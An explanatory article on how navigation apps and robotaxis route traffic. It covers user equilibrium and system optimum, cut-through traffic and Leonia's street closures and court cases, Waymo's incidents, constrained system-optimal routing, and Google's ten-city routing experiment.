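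Everyone who worked on the Salt Lake City study was at Google, which has an interest in showing that its product helps. The more critical studies aren't fully independent of each other, since Alexandre Bayen supervised Cabannes's dissertation and co-wrote the Fremont study. Cabannes also co-wrote Google's study, while on leave from Berkeley. The results seem to differ more because of what was measured than because of who employed the researchers. Google measured the savings of app users, while the Fremont and Italian studies measured traffic as a whole.

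Studies that use real traffic data don't have to simulate drivers, but they can't easily separate the effect of apps from the many other changes that occur as app use grows. Cabannes compared travel times on the I-210 between Pasadena and Azusa with those on four alternative routes. On 10 March 2014, all five routes took about the same time between 4 and 5 p.m., as they would at a user equilibrium. From the first half of 2014 to the first half of 2015, peak travel times on the alternatives rose by about 20%, or five minutes, while the freeway time stayed at around 15 minutes.

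If more app users were leaving the freeway, that would explain why the alternatives slowed down. New drivers may have replaced those who left, or too few may have left to matter, which would explain why the freeway didn't speed up. However, if five minutes was a 20% increase, the alternatives originally took about 25 minutes, ten minutes longer than the freeway. On a typical evening, an app would have been unlikely to recommend them for the whole trip. The equal travel times in March 2014 may therefore have occurred only because the jams were unusually bad.

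A convincing test would compare traffic with and without apps under otherwise similar conditions. Cornacchia and colleagues doubt that this is practical, since one company can change only its own users' routes, and accidents and roadworks make it impossible to repeat a day's conditions. An experiment by Google Research in ten US cities changed the app's advice for a small fraction of trips rather than removing the app. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* (Metz, 2022) found very little information on how these apps change the way people travel. It also points out that a predicted arrival time makes a trip through congestion less uncertain, even if the trip takes just as long. Comparisons of travel time miss this benefit.

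## What happens on residential streets?

Average travel times also leave out the effects of traffic on people who aren't travelling. When an app sends drivers down a residential street to avoid a slow main road, the drivers may save time, but the people who live there get the noise, the danger and the blocked driveways. This is called cut-through traffic. Drivers who knew a neighbourhood took such shortcuts long before apps existed, but apps now show them to drivers who don't know the area.

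### How a side street becomes the fastest route

A residential street is normally slower than a main road, so through drivers ignore it until the main road slows down. Suppose 3,000 drivers an hour want to cross a town. The main road takes 10 minutes when empty, plus 5 minutes for every 1,000 cars. A chain of side streets takes 15 minutes when only residents use it, plus 2 minutes for every 100 through cars.

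If all 3,000 drivers stay on the main road, the trip takes 25 minutes, 10 minutes longer than on the side streets. An app would detect the difference at once, and drivers would switch until both routes took 23 minutes, with 400 cars an hour on the side streets.

Suppose also that 100 residents drive on the side streets in the same hour, each covering half of their length on average.

| Through cars on the side streets | Main road (minutes) | Side streets (minutes) | Total for through drivers (hours) | Delay for residents (hours) |
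|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 15 | 1,250 | 0 |
| 400 (user equilibrium) | 23 | 23 | 1,150 | 6.7 |
| 480 (system optimum) | 22.6 | 24.6 | 1,146 | 8 |

At the user equilibrium, the shortcut saves through drivers a total of 100 hours and delays residents by a total of less than 7. Total travel time falls by 7%, which would look like an improvement in a study that measured only the total. Each resident loses 4 minutes and benefits from the shortcut only on days when they cross town themselves.

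The system optimum is even worse for the residents, because it puts another 80 cars on their streets. At the user equilibrium, one more car on the main road adds a total of 13 minutes to other people's trips, while one more on the side streets adds only 9, including 1 minute for residents. With other travel-time functions, the system optimum could use the side streets less than selfish drivers do. But minimising total travel time doesn't protect a neighbourhood unless somebody also puts a value on the traffic's effects there.

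In this example, the best number of through cars on the side streets depends heavily on that value. If the nuisance from each car is as bad as 4 minutes of extra driving, the best number happens to be 400. If it's as bad as 24 minutes or more, the best number is zero.

### What travel time leaves out

A street's travel-time function leaves out some of the delays that traffic causes. In BTPM's *New Jersey Town Restricts Streets From Commuters To Stop Waze Traffic Nightmare* (2018), a resident of Leonia, New Jersey, describes needing 10 or 15 minutes to back out of her driveway through a line of cars. The function for her street measures only the time to drive along it, so it doesn't include her wait.

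Delays at junctions are also easy to miss. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* quotes an example from Jane Macfarlane in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. A small street meets a larger one at a stop sign, which engineers installed because the larger street was quiet enough for drivers to cross after a short wait. Once apps send more cars along the larger street, gaps in traffic become rare and a queue builds at the stop sign, possibly reaching back into other streets. Drivers on the larger street may notice nothing, because the delay falls on the people trying to cross. An app that compares routes by their own travel times would therefore still recommend the larger street.

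Other problems are unrelated to driving time. Macfarlane mentions very steep streets and streets with schools or many pedestrians, which apps often don't take into account. Leonia's police chief, Thomas Rowe, made the same complaint in the Daily Herald's *Beset by traffic via navigation apps, town restricts access*, saying that an app can use any open road, however narrow, even through a school zone. As described earlier, Google Maps scores roads on size and directness, but a wide, direct street can still have a school on it.

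Through traffic also wears out roads that other people pay to maintain. According to its master plan (Borough of Leonia, 2022), Leonia maintains every road within its borders except an interstate highway, a state road and a county road. Commuters who live elsewhere don't pay local taxes towards the upkeep. The plan describes most local roads as residential and "typically not intended to carry through traffic".

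City engineers may not know about the change until residents complain. Macfarlane explains that planners have traditionally predicted traffic from an area's population, and that the app companies don't share their data with planners. A signal or stop sign that suited the predicted traffic may be wrong for the traffic an app sends.

### Leonia closes its streets

Leonia is a borough of about 9,200 people, roughly two miles from the George Washington Bridge into New York. The interstate curves around its northern edge on its way to the bridge, so some commuters leave the highway and cross Leonia on Fort Lee Road to avoid the queue. When the main roads fill up, drivers move onto the side streets. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018) notes that Leonia had been a popular detour for decades, but the police blamed navigation apps for a sharp rise in traffic.

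On January 22, 2018, the borough of Leonia closed about 60 streets to through traffic and left three main roads open. Olohan reports in *Leonia road closures called 'legally invalid'* that the closures applied every day from 6 to 10 a.m. and from 4 to 9 p.m. Residents hung yellow tags in their cars, and anyone with a destination there could still use the streets. Other drivers risked a $200 fine.

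The closure was a way to change the apps' maps as well as drivers' behaviour. The mayor, Judah Zeigler, told the news programme Here & Now that Leonia had worked with Waze and Google Maps for some time, and that the companies could remove its streets from their routes only if the streets appeared as restricted. Waze updated its app and publicly applauded the borough. It also said that spreading congestion over public roads, "big and small", was a problem long before GPS apps.

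Leonia may not have needed many fines, because the apps no longer recommended the side streets. WABC's *New Jersey town begins issuing $200 tickets to non-local drivers* (2018) reported that police began writing tickets on February 5, but BTPM reported in May that the mayor said police had issued none. The police said congestion eased immediately. Zeigler said the rule had moved commuters back to the highway and the main streets, and that he had never expected it to reduce traffic overall.

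Some of the traffic may have gone to other towns. Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who sued the borough eight days after the closure began, argued that it pushed drivers into neighbouring communities. Officials in Englewood, to the north, also objected. Leonia's merchants protested that they were losing customers. Weehawken, another town near a crossing to New York, introduced similar restrictions.

Rosa also argued that if every town did the same, everybody would have to take a highway to get anywhere. That would have inconvenienced Leonia's own residents, who have to drive through Englewood, Teaneck or Fort Lee to reach the interstate because the borough has no entrance ramp.

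### Four years in court

The state attorney general's office told Leonia in March 2018 that the closures were legally invalid, but the borough kept them. The state's transport department then joined Rosa's lawsuit, and on August 30 Judge Peter Bariso struck the closures down.

The reason was technical. *Jacqueline Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (Bariso, 2018) explains that New Jersey municipalities need the state's approval for any traffic rule that affects a state road, including any rule for a street at its junction with a state road or within 500 feet of one. Leonia had closed every street on the eastern side of Grand Avenue, a state road, without approval. Bariso refused to void only the closures near Grand Avenue, because too few others would have remained to serve the borough's purpose. According to CBS News, the ruling required Leonia to take down its signs and notify Waze and the other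 apps, which still showed the streets as off limits.

Leonia passed revised rules within three weeks and asked Bariso to reconsider or suspend his decision. He declined in October. He wrote that residents merely had to leave for work or school a few minutes earlier, and he saw "no tangible harm" beyond the possibility of sitting in more traffic. This reasoning is close to a travel-time function, which counts only delay. The borough had given him little else to consider, since it described no harm to residents in its request and mostly asked for time to fix the missing approval.

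The revised rules covered about 55 streets for nine hours a day. The state's transport commissioner rejected them without examining the traffic, saying that a town had no power to create "no through" streets. The appeal judges ordered her to review Leonia's evidence properly in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2020), but did not suggest what she should decide.

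She rejected the rules again in October 2020, this time partly on the evidence. She found that the closures would create more traffic problems and hazards, that the borough's engineer had not certified them, and that Leonia still relied on a report from 1998. The state's own traffic counts did not support the closures either. She wrote that Leonia had complicated rush-hour traffic, but that the counts showed drivers leaving the highways to reach the bridge on local streets were not the cause.

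The appeal judges upheld her decision in April 2022, in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2022). New Jersey courts defer to an agency's expertise and uphold its decision if substantial evidence supports it, so the judges didn't assess the traffic themselves. The opinion doesn't give the state's figures or the dates and places of its counts.

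Leonia's 2022 plan turns to measures that don't require closing streets to outsiders. It recommends better signal timing and traffic cameras on Fort Lee Road, and suggests studying speed bumps on three residential streets that worried local people. Kelcie Ralph, a planning researcher at Rutgers University, questioned the closures as soon as they began. In *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018), she suggests making the route slower with narrower streets, one-way streets and barriers that force drivers to turn off, so that apps stop recommending it.

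This approach changes the travel times the app uses to choose routes, but it slows residents too. In the example above, speed bumps that added 10 minutes to the side streets would remove all the through traffic. The streets would be quieter and probably safer, but a resident who drives half the route would lose 5 minutes to the bumps, compared with 4 minutes to the traffic before.

### Counts and complaints

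Leonia's case shows how hard it is to tell whether apps cause cut-through traffic, even with several traffic counts. Rowe said more than 2,000 vehicles often passed through town from just one of the three nearby highway exits. Zeigler said about 4,000 cars entered Leonia during the morning and evening rush hours, and 12,000 when traffic was held up at the bridge.

The mayor's figures, as quoted by BTPM, compare ordinary days with days when something went wrong at the bridge. They are often read as showing that apps tripled traffic, and BTPM's report introduces the quotation by saying that the number tripled "almost overnight". Apps may well have made the bad days worse by showing more drivers the way through Leonia, but measuring how much worse would require a count from a similarly bad day before people had apps.

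A count of cars on a street also doesn't show which are cutting through and which belong to residents, visitors or delivery drivers. Measuring cut-through traffic requires following vehicles through the town, for example by matching number plates at its edges or using location data from phones. The state's counts and the borough's could both be correct if they covered different roads or days. The commissioner's finding was about local streets, while Leonia's plan describes commuters cutting through on Fort Lee Road, a busy county road, and names through traffic on Broad Avenue as a major concern.

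Leonia's crash records don't show whether moving commuters from side streets to main roads makes the borough safer. The borough had about 1,197 crashes from 2014 to 2018, and 27 of them involved people walking or cycling. Most of the crashes off the interstate happened on Fort Lee Road, including 170 at its junction with Grand Avenue. Moving commuters to main roads therefore sends them past the places with the most crashes. But busy junctions will have more crashes even if each car is no more dangerous there, and parents may still not let a child walk to school along a side street with few crashes.

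Elsewhere, much of the evidence is complaints. A member of the Los Angeles city council wanted the city to take legal action against Waze over safety, and a resident of Takoma Park, Maryland, reported fake accidents to the app to keep drivers away. Alexandre Bayen's group at Berkeley collected dozens of press reports of trouble on side streets in California within a short period. These reports show roughly where people were annoyed, but not how much traffic grew. Residents who have read about Waze may also blame it for cars that would have come anyway.

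According to Route Fifty, the Berkeley researchers also presented a chart in 2016 showing that drivers using apps spent many more minutes on "low-capacity roads", mostly side streets. This is more informative than a complaint because it compares drivers with and without an app. But minutes on a road depend on speed as well as the number of cars, so a driver stuck in a jam on a side street adds more minutes than one who passes through quickly. Low-capacity roads also aren't necessarily residential.

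The group also simulated a freeway accident, once with no app users and once with 20% of drivers using an app. With app users, so many drivers tried to leave the freeway that queues formed at the exits and spread back onto it. The side streets and their junctions also filled up, because they weren't designed for so many cars. Everyone, including drivers who weren't trying to leave, would have been better off if some of those drivers had stayed on the freeway.

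That result fits residents' complaints about days with accidents, but it doesn't show that apps generally put more traffic on side streets. In Cornacchia and colleagues' simulations of Italian cities, apps moved drivers towards main roads. The two results are compatible if apps favour main roads on a normal day and side streets when a main road is blocked. Leonia's mayor similarly said that far more cars arrived when there was trouble at the bridge.

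### Empty robotaxis on Battleview Drive

In 2026, residents of two American cities complained about empty robotaxis operated by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Battleview Drive is a dead-end street in northwest Atlanta. Neighbours told WSB-TV that they had first noticed driverless cars there about two months earlier, and that large groups had begun to appear in the previous couple of weeks. The empty cars drove to the end of the street, turned round and left, mostly early in the morning. One resident put out a child-shaped warning sign, which blocked the way, and eight cars got stuck at once trying to turn.

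The figure that spread from this episode, 50 cars between 6 and 7 a.m., is one neighbour's estimate for one morning. Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026) repeated it on May 15. Video from the street shows more than a dozen cars, so the nuisance was real, but the 50 may include the same cars returning several times. This hardly matters to the neighbours, since each car has to leave the way it came and 50 visits mean 100 passes in front of a house near the entrance either way. When WSB-TV's reporter visited around mid-morning, only one Waymo was circling the area, with a person in the driver's seat.

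In FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*, Waymo explains that its cars wait in busy areas so they can reach customers quickly. The company said it had "already worked with our fleet partner to address this routing behavior", but didn't disclose what had drawn the cars to Battleview Drive or how many were involved.

The most likely explanation is a fault in repositioning, the process that decides where a robotaxi goes between trips. Whatever the cause, this wasn't selfish routing in Wardrop's sense, because a dead-end street can't be a shortcut and an empty car has no passenger whose time it could save. The cars may have taken good routes to a destination they had no reason to visit. Better route choice wouldn't have helped, and neither would speed bumps, unless they made the software treat the street as too slow to be worth visiting.

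### Parked robotaxis in Westchester

*LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reported in June that Waymos had been parking between trips, at all hours, on residential streets in Westchester, a Los Angeles neighbourhood near the airport. Chuck Hudson, who had lived there for 16 years, estimated that they came to his block between six and twelve times a day, sometimes at 1 or 2 a.m. Their headlights shone through his windows, and he could hear their reversing alarms from his bedroom.

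Other residents said the cars took up parking, which airport travellers had already made scarce, though one neighbour didn't mind them because they usually left soon. Traci Park, who represents the area on the city council, said the practice broke city law. Waymo stopped using Hudson's block after he complained, and Park said the company had agreed to stop waiting anywhere in Westchester.

Unlike the loops on Battleview Drive, this parking was deliberate. Waymo said its cars park between trips to reduce congestion, save energy and shorten riders' waits. It also said studies show that waiting on the street reduces the miles the cars drive empty. That is plausible, since they would otherwise have to keep driving or return to a depot. A parked car delays traffic only if it gets in the way, so the practice could help traffic overall and still be a nuisance to a few households.

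Checking the claim would require data on how far the cars drive without a passenger, both when they wait on local streets and when they don't. A waiting spot that minimises pickup times suits the company and its customers, but a car park two minutes further away might suit everyone else better. If Waymo's cars moved from Westchester to the next neighbourhood, they would bother the residents there instead, much as Englewood feared traffic would shift to its streets when Leonia closed its own.

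### Robotaxis without freeways

Waymo lost the use of freeways in November 2026 because of incidents unrelated to congestion. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that three of its cars drove into a construction zone on November 5, and that another tried the next day to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) places the construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

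California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then stopped all its freeway rides, which it had offered in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued rides on city streets. This was the second such pause of the year, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). The first began in May, after several cars had driven into closed sections of road, and Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported at the end of July that it was ending. California's ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, and the company hasn't said when freeway rides will resume in other states.

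A robotaxi trip that would have used a freeway must now take other roads or not happen. Those roads include wide avenues as well as residential streets, so you couldn't tell from the number of affected rides alone how much extra traffic any neighbourhood gets. The cars may still route selfishly, in the sense of taking the fastest route open to them, but they are on city streets because a regulator and the company ruled out the freeway.

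The effect on side streets could also be smaller than expected. In the example at the start of this section, 400 of the 3,000 drivers use the side streets at the user equilibrium. Suppose the ban moves 100 robotaxis from the main road to the side streets. The side streets become slower than the main road, so 100 other drivers switch to the main road, and the total on the side streets returns to 400. That total would rise only if the ban forced more than 400 cars onto the side streets.

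This requires human drivers to notice the change and respond, which an app would help them do. It also works only when the main road is congested enough that some drivers already avoid it. With 1,000 drivers an hour or fewer, none would choose the side streets, so every robotaxi forced onto those streets would add to the traffic there. A freeway ban is therefore most likely to put extra cars on residential streets in the quieter hours, when residents are least used to through traffic.

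## Can a navigation app route for the whole network?

A navigation app could route for the whole network by changing the travel times its route search uses. If it counted both the driver's own time and the delay the trip causes other people, the search that now pushes traffic towards the user equilibrium would push it towards the system optimum. This is one form of network-aware routing, or route guidance that accounts for a trip's effect on other traffic. Some users would get slower routes than others, and a driver who noticed might stop following the app. Google tested a much milder form in ten US cities and reported in 2026 that traffic moved slightly faster.

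### The same search with different costs

Suppose that all 1,000 drivers take the narrower of Pigou's two roads. A network-aware app would count 120 minutes for each trip on that road, half of it delay to other drivers, and 60 minutes for each trip on the wide road, so it would send its next users to the wide road. The narrow road's figure falls by 12 minutes for every 100 drivers who move, and it equals the wide road's at the system optimum, when half the drivers have moved.

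A real app would have to estimate the congestion externality on every link. The Bureau of Public Roads formula offers a shortcut: because it makes the externality four times the driver's own congestion delay, the app needs only the link's current travel time and its empty-road time. Suppose a driver can take a freeway or a parallel road:

| Route | Minutes when empty | Minutes now | Delay added for others | Cost to the network |
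|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12 | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| Parallel road | 19 | 21 | 8 | 29 |

An ordinary app recommends the freeway, while a network-aware app recommends the parallel road, which takes the driver 1 minute longer but saves everyone else a total of 24 minutes. A very small detour can therefore save other people a lot of time, provided the two routes differ in congestion.

The shortcut works less well at a bottleneck with a queue, where the delay a driver causes depends on how soon the queue clears. To estimate that delay, an app would have to forecast the rest of the rush hour.

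A single search isn't enough either, because the costs change as drivers move. *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion* (Jahn, Möhring and colleagues, 2002) used a standard method that works in rounds. Each round calculates every link's cost from the current traffic and finds the lowest-cost route for each pair of origin and destination. It then moves some of the traffic towards those routes, choosing the amount that lowers total travel time most. The program stopped when the total was within 0.5% of the lowest possible. Moving only some of the traffic in each round avoids the swings that the highway planners of 1964 saw in their program.

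That method starts with a complete list of trips, but a live app has to advise each driver before it knows who else will travel and who will follow its advice. Jahn and colleagues point out that this is easiest when few drivers use the app, because it can ignore its own effect on traffic, or when everyone uses it and complies, because traffic will be roughly as the app predicted. Otherwise, the app has to predict compliance, and a wrong prediction can make its advice wrong too.

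### How much weight to give other drivers

An app doesn't have to count other people's delay in full. It could multiply the externality by a weight between 0 and 1 before adding it to the driver's own time. On Pigou's roads, the results would be:

| Weight on others' delay | Drivers on the wide road | Time on the wide road (minutes) | Time on the narrow road (minutes) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
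| 0 | 0% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 60 | 48 | 50.4 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 60 | 40 | 46.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 30 | 45 |

A weight of one half achieves 89% of the possible saving and leaves a gap of 20 minutes, instead of 30, between the two roads. The first drivers to move help the most because they leave the narrow road when it is busiest. Close to the optimum, moving another driver hardly changes the total travel time.

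Çolak, Lima and González found something similar in their models in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, the source of the estimates for five regions given earlier. They varied the weight a central router gave to the social good, and a moderate weight was enough to reduce total travel time significantly.

### Who gets the slow road?

At the system optimum on Pigou's roads, half the drivers take twice as long as the other half. Commuters could take turns and average 45 minutes each, but they would have to accept a slow trip one day in return for a fast one the next.

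The problem is worse for an app that only some drivers use. If 300 of the 1,000 drivers have a network-aware app, the app minimizes total travel time by sending all 300 to the wide road. Their trips still take 60 minutes, while the other 700 drivers' trips now take 42. The app would be difficult to advertise because it cuts the average trip by more than 12 minutes but saves its own users no time.

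On other networks, some drivers are worse off at the system optimum than at the user equilibrium. In the residential side-street example, drivers who use the side streets take 23 minutes at the user equilibrium and 24.6 at the system optimum. Jahn and colleagues thought few drivers would accept such sacrifices for the community, and noted that guidance systems of the time used the system optimum only as a benchmark.

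### A limit on detours

Jahn and colleagues proposed minimising total travel time using only routes that drivers might find acceptable. Each link has a "normal length", which is set in advance and doesn't depend on the traffic their method assigns. The method can use a route only if its normal length is within a set percentage of the shortest for the same trip.

The results depend heavily on the choice of normal length. Jahn and colleagues first used each link's driving time when empty. With that measure, a limit below 40% made total travel time in Neukölln, a district of Berlin, higher than at the user equilibrium. The limit ruled out roads that are slow when empty but useful when the direct route is jammed, so the program crowded drivers onto too few routes.

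They got better results by using each link's travel time at the user equilibrium. Every route drivers use at that equilibrium then counts as a shortest route, so it stays available however strict the limit is. The best permitted assignment can therefore never take more total time than the user equilibrium.

Jahn and colleagues tested this on seven networks, using the Bureau's type of travel-time function. Four covered all or part of Berlin, with trips from travel surveys, and the other three were standard test networks. The table compares the system optimum with routing under a 2% limit. "Extra time" is how much longer a trip takes than the fastest driver's trip between the same two places. For 99% of drivers, it is no more than the figure shown.

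| Network | Total time saved, system optimum | Total time saved, 2% limit | Extra time, system optimum | Extra time, 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 4.2% | 2.6% | 44% | 21% |
| Neukölln | 8.6% | 5.9% | 56% | 30% |
| Friedrichshain | 13.3% | 8.9% | 106% | 65% |
| Mitte, Prenzlauer Berg and Friedrichshain | 6.4% | 4.5% | 47% | 29% |
| Chicago (simplified) | 2.2% | 1.8% | 24% | 12% |
| Winnipeg | 1.9% | 1.8% | 21% | 12% |
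| Sioux Falls | 3.3% | 2.6% | 30% | 26% |

The 2% limit keeps between 61 and 94% of the possible saving. It removes between a third and a half of the extra time in most of the networks, but little of it in Sioux Falls. Small differences in the table mean little, because each total could be up to 0.5% above the true minimum. The limit can also be too strict, as in Berlin, where the program found no saving with a limit of 1%.

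A 2% limit restricts how slow a route would be in equilibrium traffic, but the program then changes the traffic, so the limit doesn't cap drivers' losses at 2%. On Pigou's roads, for example, both routes take 60 minutes at the user equilibrium, so even the strictest limit allows both, and half the drivers still take twice as long as the rest.

The limit better protects drivers from being worse off than before. In Neukölln, about 80% of drivers had shorter trips than at the user equilibrium, and 0.3% had trips more than 10% longer, compared with 4.6% at the system optimum. *Efficiency and Fairness of System-Optimal Routing with User Constraints* (Schulz, 2006) later showed mathematically that the method is efficient and fair when it uses equilibrium travel times.

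Computing power was not a serious obstacle even then. Finding the fastest route within a limit is much harder in principle than finding the fastest route, but the limit leaves fewer routes to consider. For Berlin, with 12,100 junctions and almost 50,000 origin-destination pairs, the program running on a desktop computer took 21 minutes with the 2% limit and 92 minutes without a limit. A live service would need to be far quicker, but it would have far better computers.

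The bigger obstacle is Jahn and colleagues' assumption that everybody uses the system and follows its advice. They also assumed steady traffic, and called both assumptions a first step.

### Google's experiment in ten cities

Google's experiment used a simpler method and made much smaller changes. In their summary of the *Nature Cities* paper *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*, Arora and Kreidieh call the experiment the first large-scale study of its kind in real traffic.

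Google chose ten major US cities that were congested and had reliable traffic measurements. In each city, it selected roughly 100 road segments that had regularly been bottlenecks or carried heavy traffic at peak times. It then modified Google Maps to rank routes through these segments lower than their travel time alone would justify. When a trip would have used one of the segments, the app preferred an alternative with a similar travel time and similar types of road, if there was one. This changed the recommended route for less than 2% of the trips that Google observed.

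Adding a penalty to a road segment is a crude version of adding the externality. Google chose the segments based on past traffic and didn't penalize the other roads. In the freeway example above, any penalty of more than 1 minute on the freeway would make an app choose the parallel road, so the penalty wouldn't need to match the 32-minute externality. But a penalty of the wrong size can send drivers to a road where they cause even more delay. Requiring similar travel times limits that risk and keeps the extra travel time small.

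### Why Google changed whole cities at once

A common test at technology companies, giving a change to a random half of users and comparing the two halves, would fail here because both halves drive on the same roads. If the app moves some trips off a bottleneck, the trips it doesn't reroute speed up too.

The comparison can even make helpful advice look harmful. Suppose an app sent a random half of the drivers on Pigou's roads to the wide road and left the others on the narrow one. This would cut trips on the narrow road from 60 minutes to 30, while drivers sent to the wide road would still take 60. But comparing the two groups would make the advice appear to add half an hour to a trip.

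Google instead ran a switchback experiment, switching the whole city between the modified and normal algorithms on alternate days for six months. On days with the modified algorithm, every trip through a selected segment was eligible for the change, so the results included the effect on other traffic. Comparing a city with itself also avoids the need to find a similar city. Because a week has an odd number of days, strict alternation tests both algorithms on each day of the week over any two weeks.

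The main weakness of this design is that the effects of one period can carry over into the next. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, studied systems in which this carryover fades at a steady rate. Halving the error of the estimate takes an experiment four times as long without carryover, but eight times as long for a standard switchback with carryover. Ignoring the data from just after each switch removes most of this disadvantage.

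How often to switch is therefore a compromise. As *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes, frequent switching keeps the two conditions balanced over time, while longer periods let earlier effects die away. A full day seems a sensible choice for traffic because most jams clear overnight, but drivers may still act on what they learned the day before. Someone who finds a bottleneck flowing well on Tuesday may try it again on Wednesday, when Google has returned to normal routing. This would blur the difference between the two kinds of day and could make the effect look larger or smaller than it was.

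*Clustered Switchback Designs for Experimentation Under Spatio-temporal Interference* (2023) describes another way to divide up an experiment, which is to group both places and times into blocks so that one area can have the change while another doesn't. This provides more comparisons but works poorly when the areas are closely connected, as parts of one city usually are, since a diverted driver may cross several of them.

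### Slightly faster roads

Arora and Kreidieh report the following changes on days with the modified algorithm.

| Roads | Change in driving speed |
|---|---|
| Selected segments | About +2% |
| All affected segments | About +0.35% |
| All affected segments, morning and afternoon peaks | +0.5% |

The affected segments include the roads that received the diverted traffic. Fuel consumption rates on the selected segments fell by 0.5 to 1%.

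These figures are medians from a statistical model that estimated the effect for each city and hour, using data from the other cities and hours to refine each estimate. The true effect is equally likely to be above or below the median, if the model is right. Arora and Kreidieh call the improvements statistically significant, but say that the estimates are more spread out for all affected segments than for the selected ones. Their summary gives averages across the ten cities, so it doesn't show whether traffic in any one city got slower.

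For an individual driver, the gains are tiny. If a trip takes 20 minutes and uses only affected roads, a 0.35% increase in speed saves about 4 seconds. Still, changing so few trips had a measurable effect, and drivers who don't use Google Maps could benefit too. In Atlanta, the modified algorithm spread traffic from the central highway across many roads, mostly around the edge of the region, adding a little to each.

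Higher speeds don't prove that total travel time fell. A driver diverted from a 5-mile route at 25 miles an hour to a 6-mile route at 29 drives faster but arrives 25 seconds later. Arora and Kreidieh say that travel times improved across the network, but the percentages in their summary are for speeds and fuel consumption rates.

As a rough calculation, if 2% of trips became 5% longer, total travel time would rise by 0.1%. If the affected segments accounted for all driving time, the 0.35% gain would easily outweigh this increase. If they accounted for a third of it, the gain would be about 0.12% of the total, and the longer trips would cancel most of it. The diverted trips may well have lengthened by less than 5%, since the alternative routes had similar travel times.

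### From 2% of trips to a whole city

The experiment compared two routing algorithms, neither of which produced the system optimum, so it doesn't show how much of the loss from selfish routing Google recovered. In the most detailed city models, that loss is 4 to 7% of rush-hour travel time, so a gain of 0.5% on the affected roads at peak times is probably a small part of it.

Changing more trips would probably help more, but the gain wouldn't grow in proportion. Multiplying 0.35% by 50 to estimate the effect of changing every trip gives 17.5%, far more than is possible in those models. On Pigou's roads, moving the first 20% of drivers shortens the average trip by 9.6 minutes, and moving the next 30% shortens it by only another 5.4. Google also started with some of the worst bottlenecks and the easiest diversions. Going further would mean diverting drivers from less congested roads or asking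 them to take longer detours, and the experiment didn't test either.

The effect might also shrink if Google made the change permanent. Suppose an app moves 100 cars an hour from a main road to a parallel one that was equally fast. The main road is now faster, so drivers who don't follow the app have a reason to switch to it. If 100 of them do so each hour, both roads return to their earlier traffic levels. In the experiment, the modified algorithm ran for only a day at a time, so people had little chance to learn that a familiar bottleneck had improved. With a permanent change, more of them would notice, and some might make extra trips or travel at busier times.

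It's unclear how strong this response would be. Many drivers keep to slower routes for years, as the Singapore students did, and Google Maps wouldn't send its users back to the bottleneck. Researchers could measure the response with a longer experiment that leaves the modified algorithm on for several months in some cities and compares them with others. The experiment would need more than ten cities to be convincing, because traffic in each one also changes for unrelated reasons.

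Google ran the experiment on its own product, chose the cities and the segments, and reported the results. Its collaborators included Alexandre Bayen and Theophile Cabannes, whose own research has often been critical of navigation apps. Their involvement is some reassurance, but a city that wanted to check the results would need traffic measurements from another source.

Arora and Kreidieh don't mention telling drivers about the experiment or asking for their consent. Drivers who ask for directions normally expect the best route for their own trip. App companies change their algorithms all the time without asking, and a detour of a few seconds does little harm, but hiding the reason for a longer detour would be harder to defend. Telling drivers might lead some to refuse, which would reduce the benefit. Arora and Kreidieh also don't mention consulting the cities or residents along the roads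 that received the extra traffic.

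## Could altruistic autonomous vehicles reduce congestion for everyone?

A navigation app can only advise drivers, but an autonomous vehicle follows the route its software picks. Some vehicles could therefore be programmed to be altruistic, meaning that they choose routes to lower total travel time instead of their own. In traffic models, altruistic vehicles can eliminate much of the delay caused by selfish routing, and sometimes their own passengers also arrive sooner. They can also have no effect, or slow traffic down, because human drivers change their routes in response.

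Altruistic vehicles are still mostly hypothetical. Brown and Das (2026) note in *Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities* that self-driving systems in practice often choose routes as selfishly as human drivers do. The models also assume a planner who cares only about total travel time, but a company running the vehicles may have other goals.

Researchers often treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a plan and followers respond to it. Here the leader is a planner who sets the routes of some vehicles, and the followers are all the other drivers, who then take the fastest routes they can find.

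### Altruistic vehicles on Pigou's roads

When all 1,000 drivers on Pigou's roads are selfish, they all take the narrow road and every trip takes an hour. Suppose a planner controls a share a of the vehicles, up to one half, and sends them all to the wide road. Their trips still take an hour. The others stay on the narrow road, which now takes 1 − a hours, so the average trip in hours is

a × 1 + (1 − a) × (1 − a) = 1 − a + a²

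| Share of altruistic vehicles | Their trip (minutes) | Other trips (minutes) | Average (minutes) | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| 10% | 60 | 54 | 54.6 | 36% |
| 20% | 60 | 48 | 50.4 | 64% |
| 30% | 60 | 42 | 47.4 | 84% |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 45 | 100% |

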